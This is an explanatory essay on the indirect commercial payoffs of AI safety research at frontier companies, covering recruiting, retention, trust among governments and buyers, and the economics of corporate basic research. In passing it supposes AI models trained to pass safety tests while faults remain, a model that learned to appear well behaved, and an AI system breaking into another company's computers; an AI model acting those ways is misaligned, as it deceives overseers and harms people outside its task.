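# Indirect commercial payoffs of AI safety research: recruiting, retention, and trust among governments and buyers

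## Safety research that ships no product, and the claim that it pays anyway

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their makers did not intend. Much of it happens inside the companies that build the systems. Some of this work improves the products they sell, but some will not reach a product for years, if ever. One explanation for why companies fund such research anyway is that it makes money indirectly, by attracting researchers, giving staff a reason to stay, and building trust among governments, business customers and investors.

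The employers discussed here are frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind clearly belong to this group, but it has no exact boundary. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, also grades Meta, xAI, Mistral of France and DeepSeek of China.

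Competition among AI developers is fierce. In September 2026, Huamani (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as preparing to sell shares to the public while competing with each other and trying to stay ahead of Chinese developers. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of that year was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Mowshowitz (2026) still called that growth poor in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus. A firm under that much pressure has an obvious reason to assign gifted researchers to its next model. Yet Anthropic's *Research* page lists a team that studies how language models work internally, and for years that team made no product to sell.

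### Two kinds of safety work

Product safety work changes what customers get now. It covers which requests a chatbot refuses, how reliable its answers are, and how it protects users' data and guards against misuse. Customers don't always like it. In early September 2026, OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse and slow or stop a user's task. Anthropic, which also had new models to sell, promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) compared the two announcements and treated Anthropic's as more commercially friendly.

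Long-horizon safety research is AI safety work that its funders do not expect to use in a product within about two years. The standard example is interpretability, the attempt to understand the internal workings of a neural network. A neural network consists of a huge number of numerical values that training adjusts bit by bit. Engineers do not write the rules it ends up following, so they cannot look up why it gave a particular answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the goal of interpretability to an accurate MRI scan of a model.

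Interpretability researchers look for a pattern of activity inside a model that goes with some concept, then strengthen the pattern and watch what changes. Anthropic's team found one for the Golden Gate Bridge. For a couple of days in 2024, the company let the public talk to a version of Claude, its chatbot, with that pattern strengthened, and it brought up the bridge whatever people asked about. In an interview late that year (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei called the release half a joke. He also said that interpretability still had no commercial application after three or four years, though some early trials had begun.

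Safety research that ships no product can later become part of one, and training on human ratings is the best-known example. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Amodei among them, wanted a way to give a system goals that nobody knew how to write as a formula. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one closer to what they wanted. A second program learned to predict those choices, and the first system practised until the predictor scored it highly. The researchers taught a simulated figure to do a backflip this way. They considered the method alignment research, meaning research on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. OpenAI later applied the same steps to written answers, which helped turn a model that only continued a text into one that answered questions. It released ChatGPT in 2022. By the time of the Fridman interview, Amodei described training on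 human feedback as a regular stage in building a model.

Nobody in 2017 had a chatbot of that kind to sell, but the technique later became part of what customers pay for. This is why the definition of long-horizon research depends on what funders expect rather than on the outcome. A company might fund interpretability today in the hope that it, too, will unexpectedly become part of a product. That would be a commercial reason unrelated to recruiting or reputation.

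The same teams also do both kinds of work. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, one team works on both understanding the risks of AI models and designing Claude's persona, so an outsider can't work out from a headcount how much of the effort is long-term. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also moved towards shorter-term work. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described in December 2025 how Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. A year later Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar move at Anthropic, towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Both teams judge this research by its benefits to safety, though, and customers may never pay for a technique that soon helps a company's safety staff.

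### A narrow version and a broad one

The commercial-demand explanation is the view that AI safety research grew because it made companies money. Its narrow version covers only techniques that customers pay for in products. Training on human ratings fits this version fairly well. The method made chatbots more useful, people paid for chatbots, and companies spent more on the method. This explains the method's growth after ChatGPT better than its beginning, when there were no buyers.

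Interpretability research doesn't fit the narrow version at all, because a company that paid researchers for years, published their results for rivals to read and sold nothing they made was not responding to customers. Someone who holds the narrow version can admit that such teams are an exception. The broad version instead widens the idea of making money to include any benefit to the company, including benefits to its staffing, reputation and political standing. People need this version mainly to explain long-horizon teams.

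The broad version of the claim relies on indirect payoffs, meaning money that a company gains or saves because a research team exists, without selling anything the team produces. Proponents usually name four channels, or routes by which these payoffs arrive.

- Recruiting: a serious research programme may attract safety-motivated researchers, people whose choice of employer depends partly on how the employer treats the dangers of AI, and some may accept a wage discount, giving up pay in exchange for something else the job offers, such as its purpose or the freedom to publish.
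- Retention: the same programme may keep people from leaving, which spares the company the cost of replacing them.
- Governments: officials who trust a company's experts may give it better regulatory standing, meaning access, trust and lenient or favourable treatment.
- Customers and investors: people who cannot inspect a model for themselves may treat expensive research as a costly signal, an act that shows a hidden quality because those who lack the quality would find it too expensive.

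One hire shows how recruiting might turn into money. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote about moving to Anthropic after almost seven years at a grantmaker, where he had worked on how much is at stake in advanced AI. His new job was to help design Claude's character, which is part of the product, so a person who came to AI through worry about its dangers can end up improving what the company sells. One career move doesn't show what drew him to Anthropic, let alone whether its long-horizon research did.

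Caution can also lose a company business. Anthropic refused to let its models serve mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide. The dispute was over limits on use, not research, but anyone who counts political goodwill among the returns to caution also has to count the goodwill lost here.

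### Critics, defenders and forum writers

Critics, some of whom want AI development to slow down or stop, agree that safety research pays indirectly, but they mean it as an accusation. They say a safety team lets a company hire idealistic engineers who would otherwise stay away and reassure politicians who might otherwise impose stricter rules. They call this deception safety-washing, after greenwashing, because it makes a company look more careful about AI dangers than it is. For example, a company might give interviews about a safety team that has little say over what the company releases, or answer worries about catastrophe by talking about how polite its chatbot is.

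Safety-washing is hard to prove. An outsider can check a company's environmental claims against its emissions, but researchers disagree about which approaches to AI safety work. Politeness and freedom from bias may even be a reasonable place to start. Some comparisons between companies do exist, and in the summer of 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. But a bad grade is not evidence of safety-washing, because a company that promises little and does little has not misled anyone.

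Long-horizon research is also an odd way to win goodwill. Work on whether AI might one day escape human control sounds strange to most people, and a company that only wanted the public to like it could find easier ways. The critics' best reply is that the audience for this work, though small, includes many skilled machine-learning researchers and some people with influence over policy. That seems partly right, but it means safety-washing of this kind would have to work mainly on possible recruits and a few well-informed officials, who are also the people best placed to recognize it.

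Defenders of the companies say that acting responsibly can also be good for business. Amodei describes a "race to the top", which Fortune (2025) explains as companies competing to build safer systems rather than rushing out products without minding the risks. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that ties stricter security and release measures to the dangers a model poses, and that the others followed within months. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that interpretability work is "often a draw" for people who join Anthropic, and that he asks them to tell the employers they turned down why they did so. By his account, other companies then start interpretability teams, partly because "no one wants to look like the irresponsible actor".

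Amodei doesn't claim that caution always pays. In the same talk at the Council, he said that Anthropic had held back a model shortly before ChatGPT came out, with "real commercial consequences", and that the decision set the company's culture. Supporters of the broad version would reply that culture is also an asset, since it helps to hire and keep people. They may be right, but by that reasoning almost any commercial loss could count as an investment in culture.

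Writers on internet forums about AI risk tend to treat the question as ordinary incentive analysis. Start-ups spend heavily on hiring and company culture, which hurts them in the first year and helps them for several years after, and safety research may be a similar investment. Some add that it may also be a sensible political ploy. Others want the commercial incentive to be stronger, because they expect lawsuits, fines and nervous investors to influence companies more reliably than moral concern will. Sceptics doubt that such incentives have much effect, because the benefits of good safety research are spread over the whole world and hard to credit to any one team, and companies usually spend too little on work like that.

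### Benefit, motive and dependence

Much of this dispute is hard to settle because people treat three different claims as one: that the research benefits the company in some way, that managers fund it for that benefit, and that the research would end if the benefit disappeared.

A commercial benefit from safety research is easy to show, but it doesn't by itself explain why a company funds the work. If a founder moves a company to Paris to be near family, and engineers turn out to like Paris, the company gains recruits, but they aren't why it moved. Amodei's remark that interpretability attracts recruits establishes a benefit, if one takes his word for it. In the same answer, he said the reason for funding the work was that it is a way to make models safer.

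A chief executive on a popular podcast has every reason to sound high-minded, because future employees are among the listeners. A company writing a prospectus for investors is tempted to do the opposite. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wants to sound as normal as possible. If he is right, public statements are weak evidence of motive in either direction, and what managers gave up for the research should count for more than what they said about it.

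The company's legal form also leaves the question open. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". They may therefore fund research whether it loses or makes money, and most likely they have several reasons at once.

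Safety research can depend on its commercial benefits even if nobody funded it for money. If managers fund it out of pure conviction, but investors desert any company that spends much on work without a return, the research will survive only where it pays off commercially. Conversely, a company might set up a team purely to impress recruits, then keep it after recruits lose interest because its engineers have come to rely on what the team knows. Letters, budgets and decisions can be evidence of a company's motive, but evidence that the research depends on a commercial benefit has to come from cases in which that benefit shrank while the reasons for worry stayed the same.

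Amodei's story about interpretability is a small example. He said that when rivals set up their own teams, it "takes away our competitive advantage". A company that wanted its team only for that advantage should then have begun to lose interest, but Anthropic still had its interpretability team in December 2026. This is weak evidence that the research doesn't depend on its commercial payoff. It is weak because once every rival has such a team, closing one's own might drive away the people it used to attract.

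## How a research team can earn money without a product

Whether a profit-seeking company keeps paying for a safety team depends on what else it could do with the money. Some writers on AI risk describe this choice with a simple economic model. Safety work improves a company's brand and prevents harm that would lead to lawsuits or new rules. The first dollars spent on it earn a good return, but later dollars earn less because the company deals with the most damaging problems first. Returns also fall for capabilities work, which makes models more powerful. The company moves money towards whichever use earns more until the last dollar spent on each earns the same. At this point, which economists call an equilibrium, moving money in either direction would reduce the company's total return.

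Suppose the company earns B(S) from spending S dollars on safety and K(C) from spending C dollars on capabilities. It divides its spending so that B′(S) = K′(C), where the prime marks the extra earnings from one more dollar. Only the last dollar matters to this split, so a company might earn ten dollars for every dollar of its first million spent on safety and still be right to stop at two million. So safety can be profitable without companies doing plenty of it.

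### What the model implies for outside money

Suppose a charity pays for safety work that AI companies want anyway, such as training models to refuse harmful requests, and publishes the results. If a company can raise as much capital as it likes at a fixed cost, it cuts its own safety spending by the full value of the charity's work, and the total amount of safety work stays the same. If the company's budget is fixed, the charity's work has the same effect as a cash gift. A company that would put $3 of any extra $100 into safety ends up with about $3 more safety work for every $100 the charity spends, and moves the other $97 from its own safety budget to capabilities.

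The model has a similar implication for careers. Someone who takes a safety job that the company would have filled anyway adds only the difference between their work and the next candidate's. If they also accept less pay because they care about the cause, the company can spend the savings on building stronger models faster. The wage discount that makes safety research attractive to a company can therefore work against employees who want AI development to slow down.

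All this applies to work that companies want for commercial reasons, and much less to ambitious research that may only become useful later, which companies would mostly not have paid for. The distinction is less clear under the broad version of the commercial-demand explanation, in which companies have a commercial reason to fund long-horizon teams too. Even so, a charity that pays for interpretability at a university probably displaces little company spending. A company that funds a team to attract recruits benefits from employing the researchers itself, because a university's paper doesn't give recruits a team to join. Outside money could even raise the recruiting payoff by bringing more people into the field who care how an employer treats safety.

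But the broad version also predicts small teams. Recruits and officials may be more impressed that a company has an interpretability team at all than that the team has grown from 50 people to 100. If so, the return on each additional researcher falls quickly, and a company that wanted only the indirect payoff would stop hiring early.

### Where the model may fail

The model assumes that managers care only about money. Some companies may well spend more on safety than profit requires, and Anthropic's legal form allows its directors to do so. This doesn't remove the problem for the charity, because managers who care about the total amount of safety work also have less reason to pay for more once another funder has paid for some. They differ from managers who care only about money in what they do with the savings, and a donor who trusts them to use the money well need not mind.

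In the model, every dollar of safety work also counts about equally, though the same job can be done well or badly. A team that only wants good scores on a safety test can train an AI model to pass the test while the underlying fault remains. People who worry about catastrophe have more reason to look for the fault, so who fills a post can matter a good deal, even if the company would have filled it anyway.

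The commercial return on safety also changes from year to year. After an AI system breaks into another company's computers, for example, lawsuits and strict laws look more likely, and safety work becomes more valuable to every developer. Companies then spend more on it, accidents become rarer, worry fades, and spending falls again. Some people conclude from this that preventing small, visible accidents today may be useless or even slightly harmful, because those accidents would have led to better laws.

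That conclusion seems to be a weak guide to action. It depends on accidents being small enough to survive and visible enough to alarm people. Governments may react too little or too much, and companies may respond to a minor accident with repairs that prevent a more instructive one. A model that has learned to appear well behaved would cause no alarm. The narrower claim that the commercial return on safety rises after accidents is much easier to accept.

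For long-horizon research, the most doubtful assumption is that managers know how much the last dollar they spend earns. Companies had trouble estimating this for ordinary science long before anyone paid for AI safety research.

### Why companies have paid for science

Basic research is done to understand something, without a particular product in view. American businesses carried out nearly 26% of the country's basic research in 2015 and spent more than $22 billion on it, according to *Back to Basics* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2017). This spending looks like a poor investment, because nobody knows whether a result will be useful, and rivals can use it too once the researchers publish it.

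*Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* (Rosenberg, 1990) gives several reasons. Basic research is a very long-term investment, so it suits established companies that can plan far ahead, and some start-ups whose backers will accept a large risk for a large prize. Some of it happens by accident, as in 1964, when two scientists at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, were trying to explain the noise in a radio antenna and found radiation left over from the early universe. Employees hired to solve a practical problem may also want to understand it. A company may need to take part in a research community to keep up with it. Finally, where a government is the main buyer, basic research can show that a company is competent.

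Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, take it in and use it commercially depends largely on what the firm already knows. They give the example of students who had learned the programming language Pascal and then learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Similarly, a company that does its own research can make better use of other people's. It may pay for basic research less for any particular finding than for the background knowledge that lets it respond quickly when a competitor makes a major advance.

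A company can't simply buy this ability when it's needed, because new experts take time to learn how the company works and what it needs. In a fast-moving field, a firm that stops investing may never catch up, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. Its remaining staff don't understand the early signs that the field is becoming valuable, so managers see no reason to return to it. If they recognize the field's value later, catching up costs more because the firm has less knowledge to build on.

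To test the theory, they compared research and development (R&D) spending across many lines of business. If firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more where learning is harder. Basic science is usually harder for a firm to use than applied science because it isn't tailored to the firm's needs. R&D spending as a share of sales did rise more with the relevance of basic science to an industry than with the relevance of applied science. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms even seemed to spend more where more knowledge leaked to others, although this result was not statistically significant by every method. These results are decent evidence that firms do research partly to learn, but they concern R&D as a whole, so applying them to basic research is an inference.

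Arora and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that companies do science mainly to use it in their own inventions. They studied 4,736 American listed companies from 1980 to 2006, counting their employees' scientific papers and the patents that cited those papers. A company that publishes to impress regulators, customers or recruits should welcome others building on its work, because that makes the work look important, while one that wants the science for its own inventions should dislike close rivals doing so.

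The companies published more when their own patents cited their papers, and less when rivals used them. One citation from inside the company raised later publishing by the same amount that four from outside lowered it. This pattern does not fit companies that invest in research mainly to attract talent or send signals. Arora and colleagues also point out that the recruiting explanation doesn't say why a company would want scientists if it has no use for their science.

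The word "principally" matters because a company that uses research in its inventions can also benefit from it in other ways. The same paper reviews evidence of these other benefits, including Stern's estimate that scientists may accept 20% lower wages for more autonomy and Azoulay's finding that drug makers' publications influence which anti-ulcer drugs doctors prescribe. These benefits seem real, but research spending in this sample did not mainly follow them.

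### Why many of them stopped

Indirect payoffs did not save the big corporate laboratories. Bell Labs employed 15,000 people at its peak in the late 1960s, about 1,200 of them with doctorates, according to *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018). Managers later came to see Xerox as more typical. Its laboratory invented the graphical user interface, which uses windows and icons, but Apple and Microsoft made the money from it. Research fell from 28% of American corporate R&D in 1985 to under 20% in 2015. The rest went to development, the work of turning knowledge into products.

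New companies that did no science were only part of the retreat. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi found in *The decline of science in corporate R&D* that companies already publishing in the early 1980s cut their yearly output of papers by about 25% per decade. IBM published 1,212 papers in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 853 to 3,626. Investors, like managers, seem to have come to value science less. For companies with established research programmes, each paper was associated with about $900,000 of stock market value in the 1980s. That figure fell to about $295,000 by the end of the 1990s, while patents kept their value.

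Arora and colleagues tentatively conclude that companies published less because the private benefit of doing science had shrunk. If rising research costs had been the reason, the knowledge companies already had should have become more valuable, as old houses do when building costs rise, but its value fell. Science was still useful, and corporate patents kept citing it. But companies could increasingly get what they needed from universities and start-ups, so they had less reason to produce it themselves.

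### Which reasons carry over to safety research

The argument about absorptive capacity applies best to AI safety research. Suppose a competitor publishes a way to tell from a model's internal activity when it is lying. A company with its own interpretability team could quickly judge whether the method works and adapt it to its own models. A company without one might have to wait for new staff to learn how its systems work. This indirect payoff falls outside the usual four channels because the company gains without impressing anyone. It could explain why a company keeps a team that recruits no longer find unusual, but probably not why the team is very large, since a small group may be enough to follow what others publish.

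A company's reason to do its own research also depends on how much it can get from outside. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues argue in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* that companies built laboratories between the world wars because science was opening up new opportunities while American universities were still underdeveloped. AI safety is in a somewhat similar position. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, AI companies increasingly do safety research themselves, as do non-profits that have more resources and move faster than universities. A company that wants this knowledge therefore has few outside sources. If outside groups become much stronger, the later history of corporate science suggests that companies will leave more of the research to them and keep enough expertise to use the findings.

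Alignment research, too, can lead to a profitable discovery by accident. Training on human ratings is the famous example, but one success is little evidence of how often alignment research produces something that customers pay for. The company that makes a discovery also may not be the one that profits from it, as happened with Xerox.

Rosenberg's point about long-term planning does not fit frontier AI companies well. AT&T had a telephone monopoly and could wait decades for a result. AI developers face strong competitors, and some are preparing to answer to public shareholders. Arora and colleagues list impatient investors among the possible causes of the decline in corporate science, although they consider the evidence far from conclusive. Google can presumably be more patient than a younger company that depends on its next funding round.

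Research can only partly reassure a government buyer about an AI company. A navy buying radar wants to know whether the supplier can build it. An official dealing with an AI company also wants to know whether the company will hold back a dangerous product, and a brilliant paper is weaker evidence of that than of technical skill.

A company usually loses when a rival copies research it paid for. With safety research it may gain, because a disaster at one AI company could bring strict rules for all of them. However, Amodei has complained that imitation removes a competitive advantage, and a safety team is less useful in hiring if every rival has one. The gain from being copied probably outweighs the loss for a method that prevents accidents, but not for a team that exists to attract recruits.

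It is risky to apply the results on corporate science directly to AI safety research. If an AI company keeps funding safety research that mostly its rivals use, it is probably not doing so for its own products. It might want a good reputation, fewer accidents across the industry, or safer AI, and citation counts would not distinguish between these motives. Patents are also a poor guide, since engineers can build a safety technique into a model without anyone patenting it.

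### An invented company

This example uses invented figures to illustrate the sums involved. A company has 2,000 technical staff who each earn $1 million a year. It also has a 50-person long-horizon safety team that sells nothing and costs $100 million a year, including computing.

The team breaks even if its presence lowers the pay that technical staff require by 5%, which saves $100 million on a $2 billion payroll. It also breaks even if it prevents 20 departures a year that would each cost the company $5 million in recruitment, lost knowledge and delayed projects. A 2.5% saving on pay combined with ten prevented departures would also be enough to break even.

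Most of the staff may not care about the team, which would make both targets harder to reach than they sound. Suppose only one in ten, or 200 people, are motivated by safety. If nobody else accepts lower pay, those 200 would have to work for half their normal salary to save the company $100 million. The target for departures is more plausible. If 15% of the 200 leave each year while the team exists, 25% would have to leave without it. That is a big difference, though perhaps not an absurd one for people who joined because of the company's attitude to safety.

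Suppose the team does prevent 20 departures a year. With yearly attrition of 15%, the company expects 300 of its 2,000 technical staff to leave, and without the team it would expect 320. But the number varies by chance even if nothing at the company changes. If people decide independently, the standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of these chance swings, is √(2,000 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 16. Even with the team, 320 or more people would leave by chance in about one year in nine.

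Comparing one year with the team to one year without it is even less reliable, because both numbers vary. The standard deviation of the difference is about 23, larger than the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard, the company would need about ten years of records with the team and ten without it, and almost everything else about the company would change in that time. Real departures also come in clusters, for example when a rival hires a whole group or a share sale makes many employees rich at once, so the true standard deviation for a single year is probably larger than 16.

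Chance is less of an obstacle when comparing pay. Suppose a second company also has 2,000 technical staff, and individual pay at both companies has a standard deviation of $500,000. Chance would typically shift the difference between the two averages by only about $16,000, so a 5% discount, worth $50,000 a person, would stand out. Its cause would be harder to identify. Staff might accept less because they expect the company's shares to rise, or because they like its city or their colleagues. Isolating the effect of the safety team would require an otherwise identical company without one.

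An indirect payoff can therefore decide whether a $100 million team pays for itself, yet barely show up in the company's own staff records. Cohen and Levinthal acknowledged a similar problem with absorptive capacity. Because its benefits are indirect, they wrote, "one can have little confidence that the appropriate level" of investment is reached.

This is a problem for the model of the last dollar, which works only if managers can compare the return on safety with the return on capabilities. They may have fairly good figures for what a better AI model earns but only a guess about what the safety team saves. Managers could believe for years that the team pays for itself, or that it wastes money, without this company's records proving them wrong.

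## Recruiting: whether safety research attracts staff

A long-horizon safety team can pay for itself through recruiting only if four things are true:

1. Some able researchers and engineers care how their employer treats the dangers of AI.
2. They judge employers partly by their long-horizon safety research.
3. Because of that research, they accept less pay or join a company they would otherwise have refused.
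4. The company gains more from this than the team costs.

Safety research pays off through recruiting only when it attracts people who build or sell products. An engineer who trains the next model counts if the safety team was part of the reason for choosing that company. A safety researcher counts only after moving to product work. Until then, someone who joins the interpretability team, for example, is part of what the team costs, because the company pays for their salary and computing and sells nothing they make. If they turned down a rival that offered $200,000 a year more, the team costs $200,000 a year less than it might have, but it still hasn't earned anything.

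### Who cares about safety

Anthropic's early history is good evidence that safety-motivated researchers exist. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to find how to do the most good and came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Prominent people in the safety community urged engineers to apply, which gave the small start-up free help with recruiting.

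This is the most favourable case for the recruiting argument. People who came because of safety helped build a company worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, in November 2026. Even a tiny contribution to that value would repay many years of interpretability research. But the early recruits were also joining founders who had left OpenAI over safety and promised to do better. Nobody knows how many would have come for the founders and their promise alone, without the research programme.

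Some of the people who make the models more powerful are also concerned about safety. Jacob Coxon spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He resigned in September 2026 and left the AI industry, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. Anthropic's head of alignment science agreed with him the next day, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us*. The recruiting argument depends on employees like Coxon, who worked on the product and cared enough about its dangers to give up his job. But his resignation doesn't show why he joined Anthropic.

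It is much less clear how common such people are. Nolan reported in October that Anthropic's prospectus acknowledged concern about catastrophic risk even "within our organization", but that could describe fifty of the company's more than 5,000 employees or three thousand. Former staff told Nolan that the company has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. The safety community is small, so a company that hires thousands of engineers has to take most of them from elsewhere.

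A safety team may also help a company recruit product staff indirectly. People who follow the field report that far more people apply for safety jobs at frontier companies than the companies can hire. Some rejected applicants might take an engineering job at the same company and hope to transfer. If so, a safety team of fifty could attract several times that number of people to other departments. This is a guess, but a company could check it by looking at where its rejected safety applicants ended up.

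### What they judge an employer by

Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that interpretability is often a draw for people who join Anthropic. This is the most direct statement that research influences their choice. Its main weakness is that he didn't say which jobs they took. If most of them joined the interpretability team, he was describing how Anthropic staffs that team, which is a cost, and his remark is little evidence about what attracts engineers or salespeople.

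It is also unclear whether recruits are drawn by concern about safety or by interest in the science. Many people with no worries about catastrophe would enjoy interpretability work, especially with the newest models and plenty of computing power. If curiosity is the main attraction, a company could get the same recruits by funding any interesting research that they could publish. Recruiting would then explain why the company funds research, but not why it chose safety research in particular.

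People discussing jobs at frontier companies on internet forums mention many attractions besides the safety research, including access to unreleased models, quick feedback from skilled colleagues, and prestige. A few say that money and status matter more than altruism. A frontier company could offer all of this without anyone working on long-horizon safety, so the research helps recruiting only if it makes an already attractive job more attractive.

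People who judge employers on safety seem to weigh leaders' decisions at least as heavily as research. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they distrusted its leaders, even though OpenAI already did alignment research and Amodei had done some of it himself. Anthropic is now losing supporters in a similar way. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build ever more powerful AI. Mowshowitz describes building AI this way as Anthropic's core business plan.

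The company had kept its interpretability team in the meantime. For these critics, at least, good research didn't make up for a plan they consider reckless. It seems more likely that safety-motivated people would avoid a company with no serious research but need more than research to join one. If so, a company can't count on keeping the recruiting benefit just by continuing to pay for the team.

### Whether people give up pay for purpose

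Economists have studied whether people in other industries accept lower pay for work they find meaningful. Comparing salaries alone doesn't answer this, because the most capable people tend to get both the best pay and the most interesting jobs. A brilliant biologist may earn more than a mediocre one and also have more freedom to publish, which makes it look as if freedom raises pay.

In 2004, Stern held ability constant by comparing several job offers made to the same person. The sample was biologists finishing postdoctoral posts, the temporary research jobs that many scientists take after a doctorate. Stern could then use differences between each biologist's offers to estimate how much lower the pay was for jobs that let them keep doing science. Offers with more scientific freedom came with lower pay, even when Stern left out university jobs. This pattern depended heavily on comparing offers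 made to the same person. Stern's estimate of 20% is therefore a pay discount at a given level of ability, which could easily be missed in a table of average salaries.

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, instead used experiments on workers who didn't know they were taking part in one. The first took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Burbano posed as a company and paid workers 25 cents to answer some questions. While they waited to learn whether they qualified for another one-minute job, most saw a short message about the company's gifts to charity, and the rest did not. Everyone then marked which payments between 0 and 30 cents they would accept for the extra job.

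A computer picked the payment at random, and only workers who had agreed to that amount could do the job. This rule gives workers a reason to be honest about the lowest pay they would accept, because someone who would work for 10 cents but asks for 20 doesn't get a better offer and loses the job if the computer picks 15.

Burbano kept 434 workers in the analysis. Those who saw the message wanted 14.0 cents on average, about 11% less than the 15.8 cents wanted by those who didn't. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between 5% and 10% of the time, so the average effect is uncertain. The message had a much clearer effect on workers with perfect approval ratings from past employers. It reduced the extra pay they wanted, compared with other workers, from about 7 cents to about 1 cent.

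That looks promising for a company that wants to attract the best people. However, the group that saw no message included only about two dozen workers with perfect ratings, so the result needs support from other research. Burbano cites some, in which better-qualified scientists would give up more pay for the right to publish than less qualified ones would.

In the second experiment, Burbano worked with a real start-up on Elance, a website where freelancers such as programmers and designers bid for jobs typically worth hundreds of dollars. Those who learned about the start-up's social responsibility bid 44% less. Bidders there know almost nothing else about the employer, and an effect this large seems very unlikely in markets where they know more.

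Workers in the first experiment probably accepted less pay because they took the charity message as a sign that the company would treat them fairly, as their answers to a later survey suggested. Columbia Business School's account of the research describes this as peace of mind that workers will pay for. Even someone with no interest in charity might accept less from an employer who seems unlikely to cheat them.

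Paying less doesn't benefit an employer if it attracts worse workers. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a real data-entry company to find out what kind of workers a socially responsible employer attracts. They advertised in 12 American cities. When people asked for details, the company randomly varied the wage it offered and how much it told them about its social commitments. More than 1,100 job seekers took part. Raising the wage from $11 to $15 an hour increased applications by about 32%, and describing the social commitments increased them by about 24%.

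The people it hired then entered data through a website that recorded their output, accuracy and idle time. During this stage, everyone received the same mixture of messages, whichever kind of advertisement had attracted them. Hedblom and colleagues could therefore test separately whether social commitments attracted different people and whether they made the same people work differently.

Workers who applied after hearing about the social commitments were faster and more accurate. Reminders of those commitments during the job also led people to do more per hour and spend less paid time idle, with no sign of more mistakes. In a simulation based on these results, recruits attracted by the social commitments cost about 25% less per unit of work. A programme costing $1 million a year would pay for itself at a company with at least 411 such workers, though this threshold comes from a model of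 the company rather than its accounts. Hedblom and colleagues also mention a related experiment in which social responsibility led some employees to misbehave.

### From data entry to AI research

Stern's biologists are the closest match to AI researchers, because they were highly trained scientists choosing between real jobs. But they accepted lower pay for something in their own work. Burbano distinguishes the meaning people get from the work they do from the meaning they get from where they do it. A safety researcher can get both, but an engineer who improves Claude's answers for business customers doesn't get to publish papers on neural networks just because another team does. Stern's discount therefore mostly suggests that safety researchers will accept lower pay, which reduces the cost of the team, and is only weak evidence that anyone outside the team will.

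The other two studies test whether workers value something good about their employer that is not part of their task, which the recruiting argument assumes. But the workers in these studies were very different from AI researchers. Deciding whether to accept 14 or 16 cents for one minute's work is not a career choice. The workers also knew little about the employer beyond the message, whereas an AI researcher can ask former colleagues what a company is like. If a charity message works mainly by reassuring strangers that they will be treated fairly, it should matter less to people who can check.

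It is harder for job candidates to check whether a company is cautious about AI than whether it treats staff fairly, though. A friend who works there can describe the hours, but may not know whether managers would delay a dangerous model when a rival is about to release one. A visible safety research programme might still reassure candidates about the company's caution, even if they need no reassurance about pay and conditions.

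The payoff also depends on how the benefit grows with salary. The threshold in the data-entry study is about $2,400 a year per worker ($1 million divided by 411), or roughly 8% to 11% of a full-time wage at $11 to $15 an hour. If a safety team brought a fixed $2,400 per employee, the hypothetical company with 2,000 technical staff would recover less than $5 million of the $100 million its team costs. If the benefit instead stayed at 8% of pay, the company would recover about $160 million. We can't tell from the experiment which is closer to the truth, because everyone in it earned similar wages.

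High pay can make people either more or less willing to accept a discount. Someone who earns $1 million a year can more easily afford to give up 10% than someone who earns $25,000. But that 10% is $100,000, and a safety-motivated engineer could take the better offer and give the difference to an independent safety group. Many effective altruists think this way. They see accepting less from Anthropic as a donation to the company, and would want to know whether the money does more good there than elsewhere.

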